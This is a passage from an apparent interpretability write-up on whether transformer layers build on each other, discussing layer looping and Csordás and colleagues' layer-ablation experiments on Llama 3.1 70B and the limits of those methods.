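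Repeating layers can suggest that layers depend on one another. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that running a block of four middle layers twice, with no further training, improves performance on some simple reasoning tasks. The second pass must make some use of the first pass's output, but the result doesn't identify the features involved.

Csordás and colleagues came closer to a handoff test for whole layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the changes propagate, and measured how much the later layer's output changed. This identified pairs of layers in which the later one builds directly on the earlier one, some of them not close together. However, removing one layer at a time misses dependence on several interchangeable sources. In the amplification case, removing only layer 1's write doesn't change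 layer 4's output, because layer 4 still receives A from layers 2 and 3.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped whole layers and let the changes propagate. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work. This would fit joint formation, in which many layers each add a share of the same prediction. However, the layers would look just as independent if each computed a different feature, and only an intervention on a single feature could distinguish the two cases.
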